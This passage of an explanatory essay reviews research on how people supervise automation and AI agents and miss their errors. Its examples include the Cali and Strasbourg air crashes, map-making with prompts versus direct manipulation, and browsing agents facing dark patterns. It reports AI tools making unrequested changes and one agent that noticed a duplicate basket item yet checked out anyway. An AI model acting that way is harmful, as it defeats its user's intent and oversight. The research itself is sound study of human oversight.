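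The same shift could make the invoice owner overlook the December question in an agent's finished work. But Endsley and Kiris measured how quickly people recovered from an obvious failure, not whether they noticed one.

### More automation, better days and worse failures

Most automated systems do only part of a task. The more of the task a system does without a person, the higher its degree of automation. A system can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry that action out, each with more or less human involvement. For example, an agent that helps with scanned files might list the date it has read from each scan and leave the owner to name the files. With more automation, it might propose names and wait for her approval, or rename all the files without asking.

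In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Higher degrees went with better performance and lower workload while the automation worked, but with worse performance when it failed and poorer situation awareness. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later defence of the result, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

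Few of the original experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. Within each experiment, it ranked the automated systems by degree of automation and again by how well people did with them, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure. For situation awareness it was −0.29, with five of eleven studies showing a loss, four no effect and two a gain. These averages measure how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how large the effects were.

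The pattern was strongest in studies that compared a system that only informed people with one that chose or carried out actions for them. In these six studies, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, although only two or three of them seem to have measured it. If the same holds for agents, the important change for the invoice owner is moving from an agent that reads dates to one that decides what to do with them.

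In the meta-analysis, "performance after a failure" meant how well people did a task by hand once the automation had broken down completely. Such a breakdown is hard to overlook, so a low score shows difficulty in taking over rather than in noticing the failure. The measure of situation awareness came closest to covering silent errors. It counted cases in which people followed wrong advice without noticing or failed to respond because the automation had not alerted them. But it also included questionnaires and direct tests of what people knew, so the −0.29 does not reflect missed errors alone.

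### Does the pattern hold in real work?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in realistic simulators, doubt that these findings apply to skilled people doing complex jobs. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of these four gave military staff a task outside their expertise. The study of air traffic controllers found no effect of the degree of automation on any of its measures, and the study of airline pilots contributed only a result on routine performance. They accepted that the pattern might help predict what happens in simple work, but objected that the meta-analysis lacked a warning against extending it to complex work.

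In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures, guided by a computerised system with different degrees of automation. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose as automation increased, and there was no sign of the expected effects on workload or on performance when something failed.

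In their reply, Wickens and colleagues conceded that the meta-analysis had lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, but disputed that this experiment was a proper test. Their most important objection was that the fault was in the plant, where a valve did not close, while the system guiding the crew kept working. They argued that a working aid could easily help people handle a plant fault, and that a test of the lumberjack effect needs the aid itself to stop or give wrong advice.

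They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference after failures. Operators' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the predicted pattern, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given those ratings too little weight.

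In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections and kept their sceptical conclusion. The objection about the valve seems strong here, because an agent that helps someone find a fault is very different from one that caused it. An agent that misfiles an invoice is both the aid and the source of the fault. But rejecting the control-room test does not supply the missing evidence from experts, so it remains unclear how large the effect is among people who know their work well.

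The debate has since shifted to what should count as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions can be too narrow or too broad, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge narrow ones. A commentary, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), emphasizes how well the interface shows what the automation is doing, including when the automation works as designed but the outcome is unsafe. Specification errors are among these cases, so a study limited to breakdowns would leave them out.

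### Seeing errors and continuing to use the tool

Research on generative AI often measures reliance, meaning how much people use a tool or act on its output. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when AI fails at things that humans find easy. Their experiment included 577 adults in the United States and was preregistered, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses in advance.

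Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one they saw a sketch of the intended diagram and a prompt that another person had supposedly written, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. Depending on the group, the tool got one, three or five of the ten wrong, and the errors fell on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. They then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

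They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them $0.50. The computer drew a random price for each diagram. Participants who bid at least that price paid it, rather than their bid, and wrote a prompt for the tool. These rules gave participants a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth, so a lower bid indicates less willingness to rely on the tool.

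People bid an average of $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. They bid an average of $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be, which suggests that people's opinions of AI can change without much change in their use of it. In an exploratory analysis, people who seldom read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, but people who followed AI more closely did not.

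Bids fell modestly compared with the rise in the tool's errors. If participants had expected the same success rate on the new diagrams and cared only about average winnings, they would have bid about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a fall of 20 cents between one error and five. Bids actually fell by 6 cents. This comparison is rough, since participants wrote their own prompts for the new diagrams and may have disliked the risk or the effort. Still, it suggests that people adjust their reliance less than the error rate alone would warrant.

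None of this shows how well the participants could detect errors, because Anthis and colleagues told them which diagrams were wrong. How much people rely on an agent also doesn't show how well they detect its errors. Someone who uses an agent all day and checks everything it produces has high reliance and may also have a high hit rate, while someone who has given up on agents has low reliance and no hit rate. Even a person who accepts a wrong result may have noticed the error and decided that it was not worth fixing.

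The two are connected, though, because only the errors people notice can make them more cautious. If an agent gets five jobs in ten wrong but its supervisor notices only one error, her experience is like that of the participants who saw a single error, and she may keep relying on the agent much as they did.

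## Pilots and the flight management computer

Since the 1980s, airline crews have supervised automation that carries out typed instructions, so psychologists and accident investigators have had decades to study how crews miss its errors. The evidence comes from skilled people doing their jobs, whereas many of the laboratory studies used students.

A pilot can steer an airliner by hand, moving the controls and watching the aircraft respond, which is close to direct manipulation. She can also set a target for the autopilot on a panel, such as a heading or a rate of descent, or type a route into the flight management computer as a list of waypoints that the aircraft flies to in order. Waypoints are named positions, such as radio beacons. Setting a target and typing a route are both indirect specification.

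### Modes and surprises

A mode is a setting that determines what a system does with an instruction. Caps Lock, for example, changes the character a key produces. Someone makes a mode error when she does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. A typist who does this sees the wrong letters at once, but the effect of a pilot's mode error may not become obvious for some time.

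Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how pilots work with automation, wrote a 1995 paper on mode errors titled *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?* Pilots have to keep track of which mode is active, which is harder when the automation changes modes without a command. For instance, when an aircraft descending on autopilot to 5,000 feet nears that height, the autopilot switches by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off. A pilot who misses such a change can make a mode error without touching the mode selector.

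An automation surprise occurs when the aircraft does something its crew didn't expect. Woods and Sarter blamed these surprises on automation that is "strong, silent, difficult to direct", meaning that it has the authority to do a great deal, gives little sign of what it is doing, and is hard to instruct. A surprised crew has already noticed that something is wrong, though perhaps late, but still has to find the cause.

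### Cali: the wrong beacon

On the night of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain while descending towards Cali in Colombia. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. In its official *Cali Accident Report* (1996), Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, found no evidence of any malfunction in the aircraft.

The flight had left Miami nearly two hours late, and the captain wanted to save time. When the controller offered a more direct landing on runway 19, instead of the runway 01 approach already in the computer, the pilots accepted after a four-second exchange. They then had to find and read a new chart, change the route in the computer, compare it with the chart, and descend faster.

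About a minute earlier, the controller had cleared them to Cali and asked them to report passing Tulua, a beacon on the way. The captain told the computer to fly "direct" to Cali, which deleted every waypoint in between, including Tulua, where the approach to runway 19 began. The pilots passed Tulua without realising it and later lost time searching for it. The map on their screens did not show beacons behind the aircraft unless a pilot requested them. Boeing had already developed a software change that kept the intermediate waypoints, but this aircraft didn't have it.

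The approach also used a beacon called Rozo, close to the runway, which the chart labelled "R". One of the pilots typed R into the computer. The screen listed twelve beacons with that identifier, nearest first, and the pilot chose the first one. It was Romeo, in Bogotá, about 132 miles from Cali. Rozo was not on the list. Both beacons transmitted the letter R, but the database could not hold the same identifier twice for one country. Jeppesen, the company that compiled it, had given the letter to the beacon in the larger city and filed Rozo under its full name. Jeppesen also supplied the paper chart, and investigators found that the pilots did not know the chart and the database differed.

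This was a specification error that looked correct to the pilots who made it. On their chart, R meant Rozo, but in the computer it could only mean Romeo. The aircraft followed the entry exactly, so there was no malfunction to trigger a warning.

When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, the map showed the proposed route as a dashed white line running off the edge towards the east-northeast, although Cali lay to the south. The line stayed dashed until someone pressed the EXECUTE button, when it turned solid magenta and the aircraft began to turn towards Bogotá. A pilot who studied the route before pressing the button could have seen that it was wrong. American Airlines also required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a change of course. Aeronautica Civil concluded that this crew did neither, mainly because they were rushing.

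The aircraft flew roughly east for about a minute, still descending. The pilots noticed that something was wrong. The first officer asked where they were and, nine seconds later, where they were heading, and the captain replied that he didn't know. But they looked for the answer in the computer and made little use of their charts, which could have helped them work out their position. The investigators plausibly attributed this to the pilots' experience and training. Pilots often find the computer confusing, and the confusion usually clears up after more key presses. They had also been trained to expect that the computer would either work or fail completely. Since it was plainly working, the captain probably assumed that he only needed to keep trying.

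The controller also had a hint that something was wrong, because the captain asked him questions about the route that made little sense given the aircraft's position. He later said that he would have pointed this out to Spanish-speaking pilots, but his English was too limited. He also had no radar to show him where the aircraft was.

The pilots eventually turned right to get back in line with the runway. By then there were mountains in between.

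### Strasbourg: the wrong mode

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 belonging to the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The autopilot was on until at least the last second before impact. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992* (1993) reconstructs the descent from the flight recorders.

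The captain had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. To set a descent on this aircraft, a pilot dialled a number into a small window on the autopilot panel. Depending on the mode, the number was either an angle in degrees or a vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute. *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the accident by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains that the window would have shown "-3.3" for his planned angle and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

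The rate of descent that an angle requires depends on how fast the aircraft is moving over the ground. With the ground speed G in knots,

feet per minute ≈ 101 × G × tan(angle).

At about 170 knots, a 3.3-degree descent path requires a descent rate of roughly 1,000 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, a slope of about 11 degrees.

Investigators could not prove why, but they thought the captain had most likely forgotten to switch to the angle mode, pressed the wrong button, or dialled the figure from his briefing out of habit while meaning to use vertical speed. They considered a fault in the panel very improbable. The button that selected the angle mode also changed how the autopilot steered left and right. Air Inter told its pilots to press it before the last turn, but the controller was still giving the crew compass headings, which were easier to follow in the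 other mode. The captain may have put off the change for that reason.

The table follows the descent second by second, using the times in the official report.

| Seconds after the descent began | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | The vertical speed pointer is at the end of its scale and has turned amber | The co-pilot confirms that the wheels are down |
| 30 | Airspeed is 192 knots and rising | The captain starts to extend the airbrakes |
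| 31 | It is about 150 feet below the planned slope | The co-pilot calls out the planned height for a beacon further on |
| 40 | It is about 550 feet below the minimum height for this distance | Neither pilot calls out the height |
| 42 | It is still descending at 3,300 feet per minute | The captain says they must watch the descent, and the co-pilot turns to their sideways position |
| 57 | It is 200 feet above the ground | An automatic voice announces "two hundred" |
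| 58 | It hits the mountain | |

The error was therefore visible in several places. The panel showed the active mode beside a number with no decimal point, and the vertical speed display stayed amber for about 40 seconds. The steep descent also raised the airspeed, which the captain noticed but treated as a separate problem. Seven weeks earlier, he had noticed another A320 descending at 5,000 feet per minute and had overridden the autopilot. This suggests that he missed the error through a lapse in attention rather than a lack of knowledge, although it was only one incident.

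Both pilots were concentrating on lining the aircraft up with the runway, because the radar guidance had left it off to one side. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* links this partly to the displays. The navigation screen showed the aircraft's horizontal position on a detailed map, but did not show its descent or the high ground beneath it. The autopilot's modes appeared as small letters and figures that a pilot had to look at directly and decode. A pilot who only glanced at them could misunderstand what the automation was doing.

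The pilots had also performed poorly as a team. They had never flown together, they communicated badly, and they left out several of the calls the airline required. The Commission of Investigation accepted this but thought that even a well-trained crew's cross-checking could weaken again, so it recommended changing the displays as well. The panel later showed vertical speed in full, as "-3300", which is much harder to mistake for an angle.

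### Warnings that do not depend on the instruction

Both aircraft were flying where their crews' entries had sent them. A ground proximity warning system can still catch such an error, because it estimates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, regardless of what the crew entered.

The Cali aircraft had a ground proximity warning system. The alarm sounded about 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended, and the pilots applied full power and pulled up but left the speedbrakes out. Aeronautica Civil reports an initial study suggesting that the aircraft might have cleared the ridge if the pilots had retracted them. Air Inter had not fitted the system to its A320s. Early versions had given many false alarms in French trials in the 1970s, and French rules did not require the system.

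American accident figures suggest that the false alarms were worth tolerating. In the five years before 1975, the FAA counts an average of 2.8 accidents a year in which American airliners flew under control into the ground. Airlines fitted the system between mid-1974 and the end of 1976, and there were no more than two such accidents in any year from 1975 to 1989. The fall was large, though other improvements may have contributed to it.

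These figures also show that crews flew sound aircraft into the ground before cockpits had flight management computers, so pilots can miss a wrong flight path without having typed anything. In 1972, for example, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet accidentally disconnected the autopilot while dealing with a landing gear problem and did not notice the slow descent that followed.

### What pilots look at

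Accident reports explain particular misses but don't show how common they are. They cover only flights that ended badly, and investigators know from the start what the crew should have noticed. In 2007, Sarter published a more systematic study with Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, who had run the Illinois tracking experiments. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew for an hour in a full simulator and faced several difficult events involving the automation. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and what they did, and examined how well they understood the automation.

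To catch an unexpected mode change, a pilot has to look at the mode indicator, understand what the change means for the flight, and act in time. Many pilots failed at the first step. They looked at basic readings, such as speed and height, far more than at indications of what the automation was set to do. They often didn't check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed mode changes the automation made by itself. In other cases, pilots looked at the indicator but didn't think through the consequences of the change, partly because they didn't fully understand the more complex modes.

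It is reasonable for pilots to give priority to speed and height, because those readings show whether the aircraft is safe at the moment. The mode indicator helps them predict what the aircraft will do next. A pilot who ignores the indicator can still notice a wrong mode from the aircraft's behaviour, but has less time to correct it.

Eye tracking alone cannot separate these stages. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 2007 study to support the point that someone can look at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. A pilot can also know something without having looked directly at it. Counting glances therefore doesn't reliably measure how many errors pilots noticed, and the researchers also needed data on the pilots' actions and understanding. The study had no group flying by hand, so it doesn't show whether those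 pilots would have caught more errors by doing so.

### Asking first or acting first

Designers can give a person authority over automation in two main ways. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits until the person approves it. Under management by exception, it acts unless the person intervenes. The EXECUTE button at Cali used management by consent, while an autopilot that levels off without the pilot's approval uses management by exception.

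Requiring a person's consent before automation acts seems safer, but it takes more time and protects people only if they can recognise a bad proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control) and could reject what the automation proposed.

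Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the controller's clearance itself set incompatible goals, such as a height and a speed that the aircraft could not reach together. In others, the clearance was sound but the automation would carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially when they were short of time, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly with the second kind.

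That last result matters most for specification. A pilot can find a contradiction from the clearance alone, but to find a bad implementation she also has to predict what the automation will do with the clearance, which is difficult if she doesn't know its rules. The pilot who chose the top beacon at Cali had the same difficulty. Approval may therefore work best when the proposal shows its consequences, such as by a line on a map, and the person has time to examine them.

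Olson and Sarter tested only management by consent, so their study doesn't show how much consent helps. The pilots might have caught even fewer conflicts if the automation had acted without asking. Every descent also contained a conflict, so the study could not measure false alarms and check whether the pilots were just reluctant to object. People who approve the actions of AI agents have a similar task, but usually without having to answer radio calls or manage a descent at the same time.

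### How far the comparison with prompts goes

A short instruction, whether a typed route or a prompt, can have effects its author did not intend, as when "direct" to Cali deleted Tulua from the route. A person who trusts either system may also keep rephrasing her instructions when it would be better to check the result another way.

Pilots have much more preparation than most people who write prompts. Both pilots at Cali had more than 2,000 hours on the 757 and the very similar 767, and colleagues described them as proficient with the flight management computer. American Airlines had warned nearly all its pilots about becoming absorbed in the computer while approaching high ground, as the Cali crew did, using the example of an earlier crash near Kathmandu. Brief advice to check the output therefore seems unlikely to be enough for users of agents. But the pilots had only minutes or seconds,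 while someone checking renamed files can usually take as long as she likes, so the pilots' failures are weak evidence of how many errors she would miss.

Cockpit commands also have more predictable meanings than prompts. In the Cali aircraft's database, R always retrieved Romeo, and each mode on the Strasbourg panel had a fixed meaning. Pilots can learn such rules, investigators can reproduce an error in a simulator, and a manufacturer can remove a known source of error for all pilots by adding two zeros to a display. There is no complete list of valid prompts, and an agent may interpret the same words differently on another occasion. This flexibility could prevent some errors, since an agent that considered the planned landing might infer that "R" meant Rozo. But it also makes the remaining misreadings harder to predict, so people are less able to learn in advance where to look for them.

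## Making maps by direct manipulation and by prompt

In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 18 people make interactive maps with a direct manipulation tool, with prompts, and with a tool that offered both. This is closer to a comparison of the same job done by hand and by typed instruction, which the studies of pilots and flight computers did not make. Twelve of the participants were professional data journalists, and the rest were students or researchers. Half of the 18 were experienced JavaScript programmers and half were near-novices, though many of the near-novices were expert cartographers.

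The direct manipulation tool, cartokit, lets users change a map with menus, buttons and sliders, and generates the matching JavaScript program as they work. In the prompt condition, participants used the web version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, with OpenAI's GPT-5 model. Copilot returned code, which participants had to paste into a separate online editor to see the map.

### How clicks and prompts become the same edits

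Cartokit treats a program as a starting point plus a sequence of small edits:

e = (δₙ ∘ … ∘ δ₁) e₀

Here e₀ is the starting program, each δ is one edit, and e is the program after all the edits. For example, when a user picks a data column from a menu, cartokit creates an edit that colours the map by that column. One function applies the edit to the JavaScript and another applies it to the map. A mathematical proof guarantees that the program and the map always match.

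The combined tool adds a prompt box to cartokit. A language model translates the prompt into the same edits that clicks produce, rather than writing code. If someone asks to see the Democratic vote share by precinct in political colours, the model might produce four edits that turn the layer into a choropleth (a map that shades each area according to a number), take the number from a column called "pct_dem_lead", divide the values into equal intervals, and apply a red-and-blue colour scheme. The user can undo these edits, and the menus and sliders change to show the new settings.

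Constrained decoding blocks any output that isn't a valid edit as the model generates its answer. The model therefore can't name a column that doesn't exist, and the program always runs and displays a map. But a valid edit can still be wrong, for example if it uses a real column that the user didn't ask for. The design prevents crashes and blank screens, which are easy to notice, but not mistakes that produce a working map.

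### Completion, time and choice

In the main task, participants received a picture of a map from *The Washington Post* and its data, and had 30 minutes to reproduce the map. Each participant did this once with each tool, with a different map each time, and the order of the tools varied between participants.

| | Cartokit | Combined tool | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who completed the map | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
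| Median time | 5 min 17 s | 7 min 11 s | Over 30 min |
| Average workload rating, from 0 (low) to 20 (high) | 4.3 | 4.9 | 10.0 |

Six of the nine participants who failed with Copilot gave up before their time ran out. The difference between cartokit and the combined tool was too uncertain to show that adding prompts slowed people down.

Ziegler and colleagues had a list of features that each map needed. If a participant declared a map finished with one missing, the researchers asked for that feature specifically, so participants could complete the map without noticing their own mistakes. The researchers did not plant errors or measure a detection rate, so their evidence about noticing comes from what they saw in the recordings and what participants told them.

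When participants could edit both by hand and by prompt, they made 2,946 edits, of which only 181 (6.14%) came from prompts. This percentage overstates how often they chose to prompt, because one prompt can produce several edits. They wrote 55 prompts and made 2,765 edits by hand, so prompts were about 2% of their actions.

Participants mostly said they worked by hand because they already knew which control to use. They prompted mainly to avoid repetitive work, such as setting the boundaries between colours one by one or copying the style of one layer to another. Ten participants stopped prompting after the model failed or took too long, some of them after a single failure. Habit may also have contributed, because all 18 had used mapping or drawing software before, while only 11 had used a language model for programming. Preferring to work by hand doesn't show that people notice more errors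 that way.

### How participants judged and repaired their maps

With all three tools, participants judged correctness mainly by looking at the map. More than half of them at some point got code from Copilot that displayed nothing. The failure was obvious, but the near-novices had trouble fixing it. They typically told Copilot that the map wasn't showing and repeated their request in slightly different words, which tended to fail again.

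Copilot could also damage a working map. One expert had a map of power plants with symbols sized by capacity, and asked for a different colour for each category of plant. Copilot added the colours but removed the sizing. The expert noticed because the change was obvious on the map.

A near-novice using the combined tool suspected that a correct map was wrong because the symbols for broadband access in different counties all seemed to be the same size. The participant looked at the program, saw that the sizes ran from the lowest value in the data to the highest, and inferred that most counties were probably near the middle. Participants said that cartokit's programs were short enough to check this way. Copilot's were often much longer, and one had 403 lines.

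The clearest example of a missed error came from a prompt in the combined tool. An expert with 15 years of JavaScript experience asked the model to shade the 2024 election layer by "pct_dem_lead", but the model used "votes_total", the number of votes. The map looked plausible, and the expert didn't notice the substitution, although they could have checked the controls and the program. Constrained decoding doesn't prevent silent errors like this one, because both columns exist.

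The controls helped other participants find out what the model had done. One asked it to group election results in steps of 0.25 and saw the map change. The controls showed that the model had switched to equal intervals, and the participant guessed that the word "increments" in the prompt had caused this. Participants often could not tell from the map alone how much a prompt had changed.

The controls also made repairs easier. When an expert asked the model to copy one layer's style to another, the map showed that the two still didn't quite match. The model had left out the edits for opacity, the grouping of values and the direction of the colour scale, so the expert made them by hand. With Copilot, participants had to write another prompt, which might break something else, or work on the code themselves. Some copied over only the parts they needed, which let them check a little at a time,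 but two of them introduced new errors this way.

Participants who used only direct manipulation never said they worried that an edit had done too much or too little. That makes sense, since they had triggered every edit themselves, but their maps could still have had errors. Someone who picks "votes_total" from a menu by mistake gets the same plausible map.

### How much of the difference comes from the mode of control

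Direct manipulation may not be the only reason for the large gap between cartokit and Copilot. Cartokit is made for maps, while Copilot writes code for any purpose. Cartokit also shows the map throughout, prevents invalid programs and produces less code. Any of these differences could have helped participants finish.

The gap in completion rates may also be smaller with newer agents. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues gave the three map tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model. It completed two maps from the written task description alone. On the third, its browser displayed the map too poorly for screenshots to show the effect of each edit, and it styled one layer wrongly and applied the wrong data transformation in another. The first author, who knew the data and the task, spotted these errors and used two more prompts to guide the agent in fixing them.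 Newer agents might therefore still depend on someone who knows what the map should look like.

Comparing clicks and prompts within the combined tool would be fairer, because both produce the same kinds of edits on the same display. But participants chose when to prompt, and tended to do it for larger jobs, where there was more to check. The study also reports individual misses but not how often they happened, so it can't show whether prompts led to more of them.

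### Confining a prompt to a selection

In an earlier study, Masson and colleagues compared DirectGPT, the interface that lets users apply a prompt to a selected word or shape, with a copy of the ordinary chat interface, using the same language model for both. The 12 participants had experience with both programming and ChatGPT. Each completed 24 short tasks editing text, code and drawings, half with each interface. Three-quarters of the tasks required changes to particular parts of the text, code or drawing, and the rest required changes to all of it.

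Participants spent about a minute less per task on average with DirectGPT than with the chat interface, and their prompts averaged 6 words instead of 20. They reached the three-minute limit in 8% of tasks with DirectGPT and 35% with the chat interface.

Selecting part of a text also reduces how much of it the user has to check. If someone selects a word and types "synonym", DirectGPT sends the model the passage with that word blanked out, asks only for a replacement, and puts the answer in the gap, so the model can't change the rest of the passage. With the chat interface, the model wrote out the whole text again, and participants had to check that nothing else had changed, which one called "basically impossible". Participants confined 68% of their DirectGPT prompts to a selection, but this doesn't show that they became better at spotting errors inside the selection.

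The 25% gain in success appears to come from participants' own ratings of how close they came to the target, which averaged 4.84 out of 5 with DirectGPT and 3.89 with the chat interface. Someone who overlooked an unwanted change could still give a high rating. The two interfaces' ratings hardly differed for code.

### Finding and repairing wrong database queries

Some software translates plain-language questions into SQL, the usual language for database queries. A wrong query can still run and return a plausible answer. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested whether interface aids help people repair such queries. The 26 participants ranged from novices to experienced SQL users and completed an average of 22 queries each in 45 minutes.

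For each query, the software randomly offered plain editing or one of these aids:

- The explanation aid broke the query into steps, described each in plain language, and showed intermediate results. Users could also correct which column or table a word referred to by choosing from a menu.
- The visual aid drew the tables, columns and connections in the query as a graph.
- The conversational aid was a chatbot that asked about the error and then generated a new query.

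| | Plain editing | Explanation | Visual | Conversational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries repaired correctly | 55% | 56% | 60% | 53% |
| Average time for a correct repair | 110 s | 111 s | 116 s | 129 s |

None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. Participants' opinions varied more than their results. Half of them ranked the explanation aid most useful, and 16 of the 26 ranked the chatbot last. When one of them asked it to change a column in one part of a query, it also changed a column in another part.

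More participants found the explanation aid useful for identifying errors than for repairing them. Its menus let them replace a wrong column but not add or rearrange parts of the query. One participant realised that a query was wrong when a step returned no results. The aid may therefore have improved detection without increasing the share of correct repairs, but the study didn't score detection separately, so it can't confirm this.

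The design also makes it hard to infer how well participants detected errors. Every query was wrong, so the study could not measure false alarms on correct ones. The analysis also excluded queries that participants left unchanged, which were under 10% of the data. Someone who mistook a wrong query for a correct one would presumably leave it unchanged, so this exclusion probably removed many of the clearest cases of missed errors.

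When participants ignored an aid, Ning and colleagues counted that query as plain editing. Experienced users ignored the explanation and visual aids about half the time, far more often than other participants. The experienced users' skill may have raised the score for plain editing and hidden some of the aids' benefit.

### Seeing the values inside generated code

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) varied what people could see but kept the way they worked much the same. They asked 17 people to judge Python code from an AI assistant. Eight of them used live programming, in which the editor shows the values the program is calculating beside each line and updates them after every edit. The other nine could run the code but had to add print commands to see the intermediate values. In the two main tasks, everyone chose from the same five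 suggestions.

One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, such as "ag", and to choose the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the suggestions handled ties correctly. The example string contained a tie, but the result was a single pair that looked reasonable. Five of the eight people with live values noticed from the intermediate counts that several pairs had the same total. The other three found the problem by reading the code or running their own tests.

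Three of the nine people without live values submitted wrong code and didn't recognise the error. One of them never ran the code. Another relied partly on a false comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically.

In the second task, which involved calculations on a table of data about dogs, two of the five suggestions were correct. Three people without live values ran out of time before they finished checking the suggestions, while everyone with live values judged them accurately. All six failures across the two tasks occurred without the live display, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.206 for each task). The result also depends on the example, because the live values would not have revealed the fault if the string had contained no tie.

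Two later projects apply a similar idea to an agent's trace. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about ten traces of real coding sessions more accurately and faster with a visual display than with the agent's ordinary log. But for some questions they had to locate an error, which is easier than noticing one unprompted. *MUSE* (2026) describes a system that reorganises the trace of a data-analysis agent into several levels of detail and lets users question it. The results suggest it made users faster, more confident and more trusting. Greater trust could mean they had checked the work well, or that they would check less in future.

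### Direct input or visible results

Direct input seems to help mainly by preventing certain errors. A person who picks a column from a menu can still pick the wrong one, but there is no request for a model to misinterpret. She also knows what she has changed, so she doesn't have to search the map for unexpected edits. The controls also present decisions that she might leave out of a prompt, such as how to group the values. This could reduce specification errors, although none of these studies counted them.

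Using the controls may also teach people what to ask for. Ten participants who had used a version of cartokit before Copilot wrote prompts that followed cartokit's menus, specifying the type of map, the data column and the grouping of values. This resembles the Illinois finding that people watched an autopilot better after steering by hand, but the evidence that using cartokit first improved participants' results is weak. Three of the four near-novices who succeeded with Copilot had used cartokit first, but so had two-thirds of all participants, so three out of four is close to what chance would produce.

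Seeing intermediate results is more likely than direct input to help people notice errors. In the live programming study, the AI wrote the code for both groups, and only the group with the live display avoided all the failures. That benefit, if real, doesn't require direct input. The invoice owner could likewise check the scanned dates if they were displayed beside the new file names, without typing any names herself.

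To notice an error, a person needs a display that shows some sign of it, and they have to look at that sign. The letter counts showed the tie, but the shading of the election map gave no clear sign that it came from the wrong column. The column's name would have revealed the error, but the expert overlooked the name, much as the 747 pilots missed changes on their mode indicators.

The combined map tool would be a good way to test the two benefits separately. Researchers could have the model sometimes choose a wrong column in response to a prompt, and show some participants each edit as it happens and others only the finished map. Any difference in how often the two groups notice the errors would then come from what they could see. To test direct input, another group would have to make the same maps by hand with the same display, although planted errors would seem as unnatural to them as to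 the invoice owner dragging her own files.

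## Supervising a browsing agent while it works

When a prompt spoiled a map, the participant could undo the edit, and no harm was done. A browsing agent can place an order, accept terms or hand over personal details, so its supervisor may notice an error too late to reverse it. She can get involved earlier by watching the agent while it works, approving its plan before it starts, or having it stop at checkpoints and wait for her.

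### Watching live

Dark patterns are website designs that push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, for example with boxes already ticked or false claims that time is running out. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. People browsed half of the sites themselves and supervised an agent on the other half, so the study compares the two on the same tasks.

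Tang and colleagues first ran six agents without supervision. Four were general-purpose language models connected to a browser. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were products made to operate a computer. The agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six of the 16 designs. Operator fell for none, avoiding 11 by itself and stopping to ask the user on the other five.

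The agents often avoided a manipulative design without showing any sign that they had recognised it. No agent mentioned more than six of the 16 manipulations in its reasoning text, and an agent could get past an emotional sales pitch just by taking the first reasonably priced product. Agents also did not always correct the problems they recognised. The Claude 3.7 agent noted a duplicate item in its basket and checked out anyway. A supervisor who read its trace could have caught the error.

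For the comparison with people, 22 participants each did eight tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. They didn't know that the study was about manipulation. As supervisors, they watched a recording of Operator at work and could pause it. Letting it play on counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. The table shows how often people avoided seven of the designs.

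| Manipulative design | Browsing themselves | Supervising | Operator alone |
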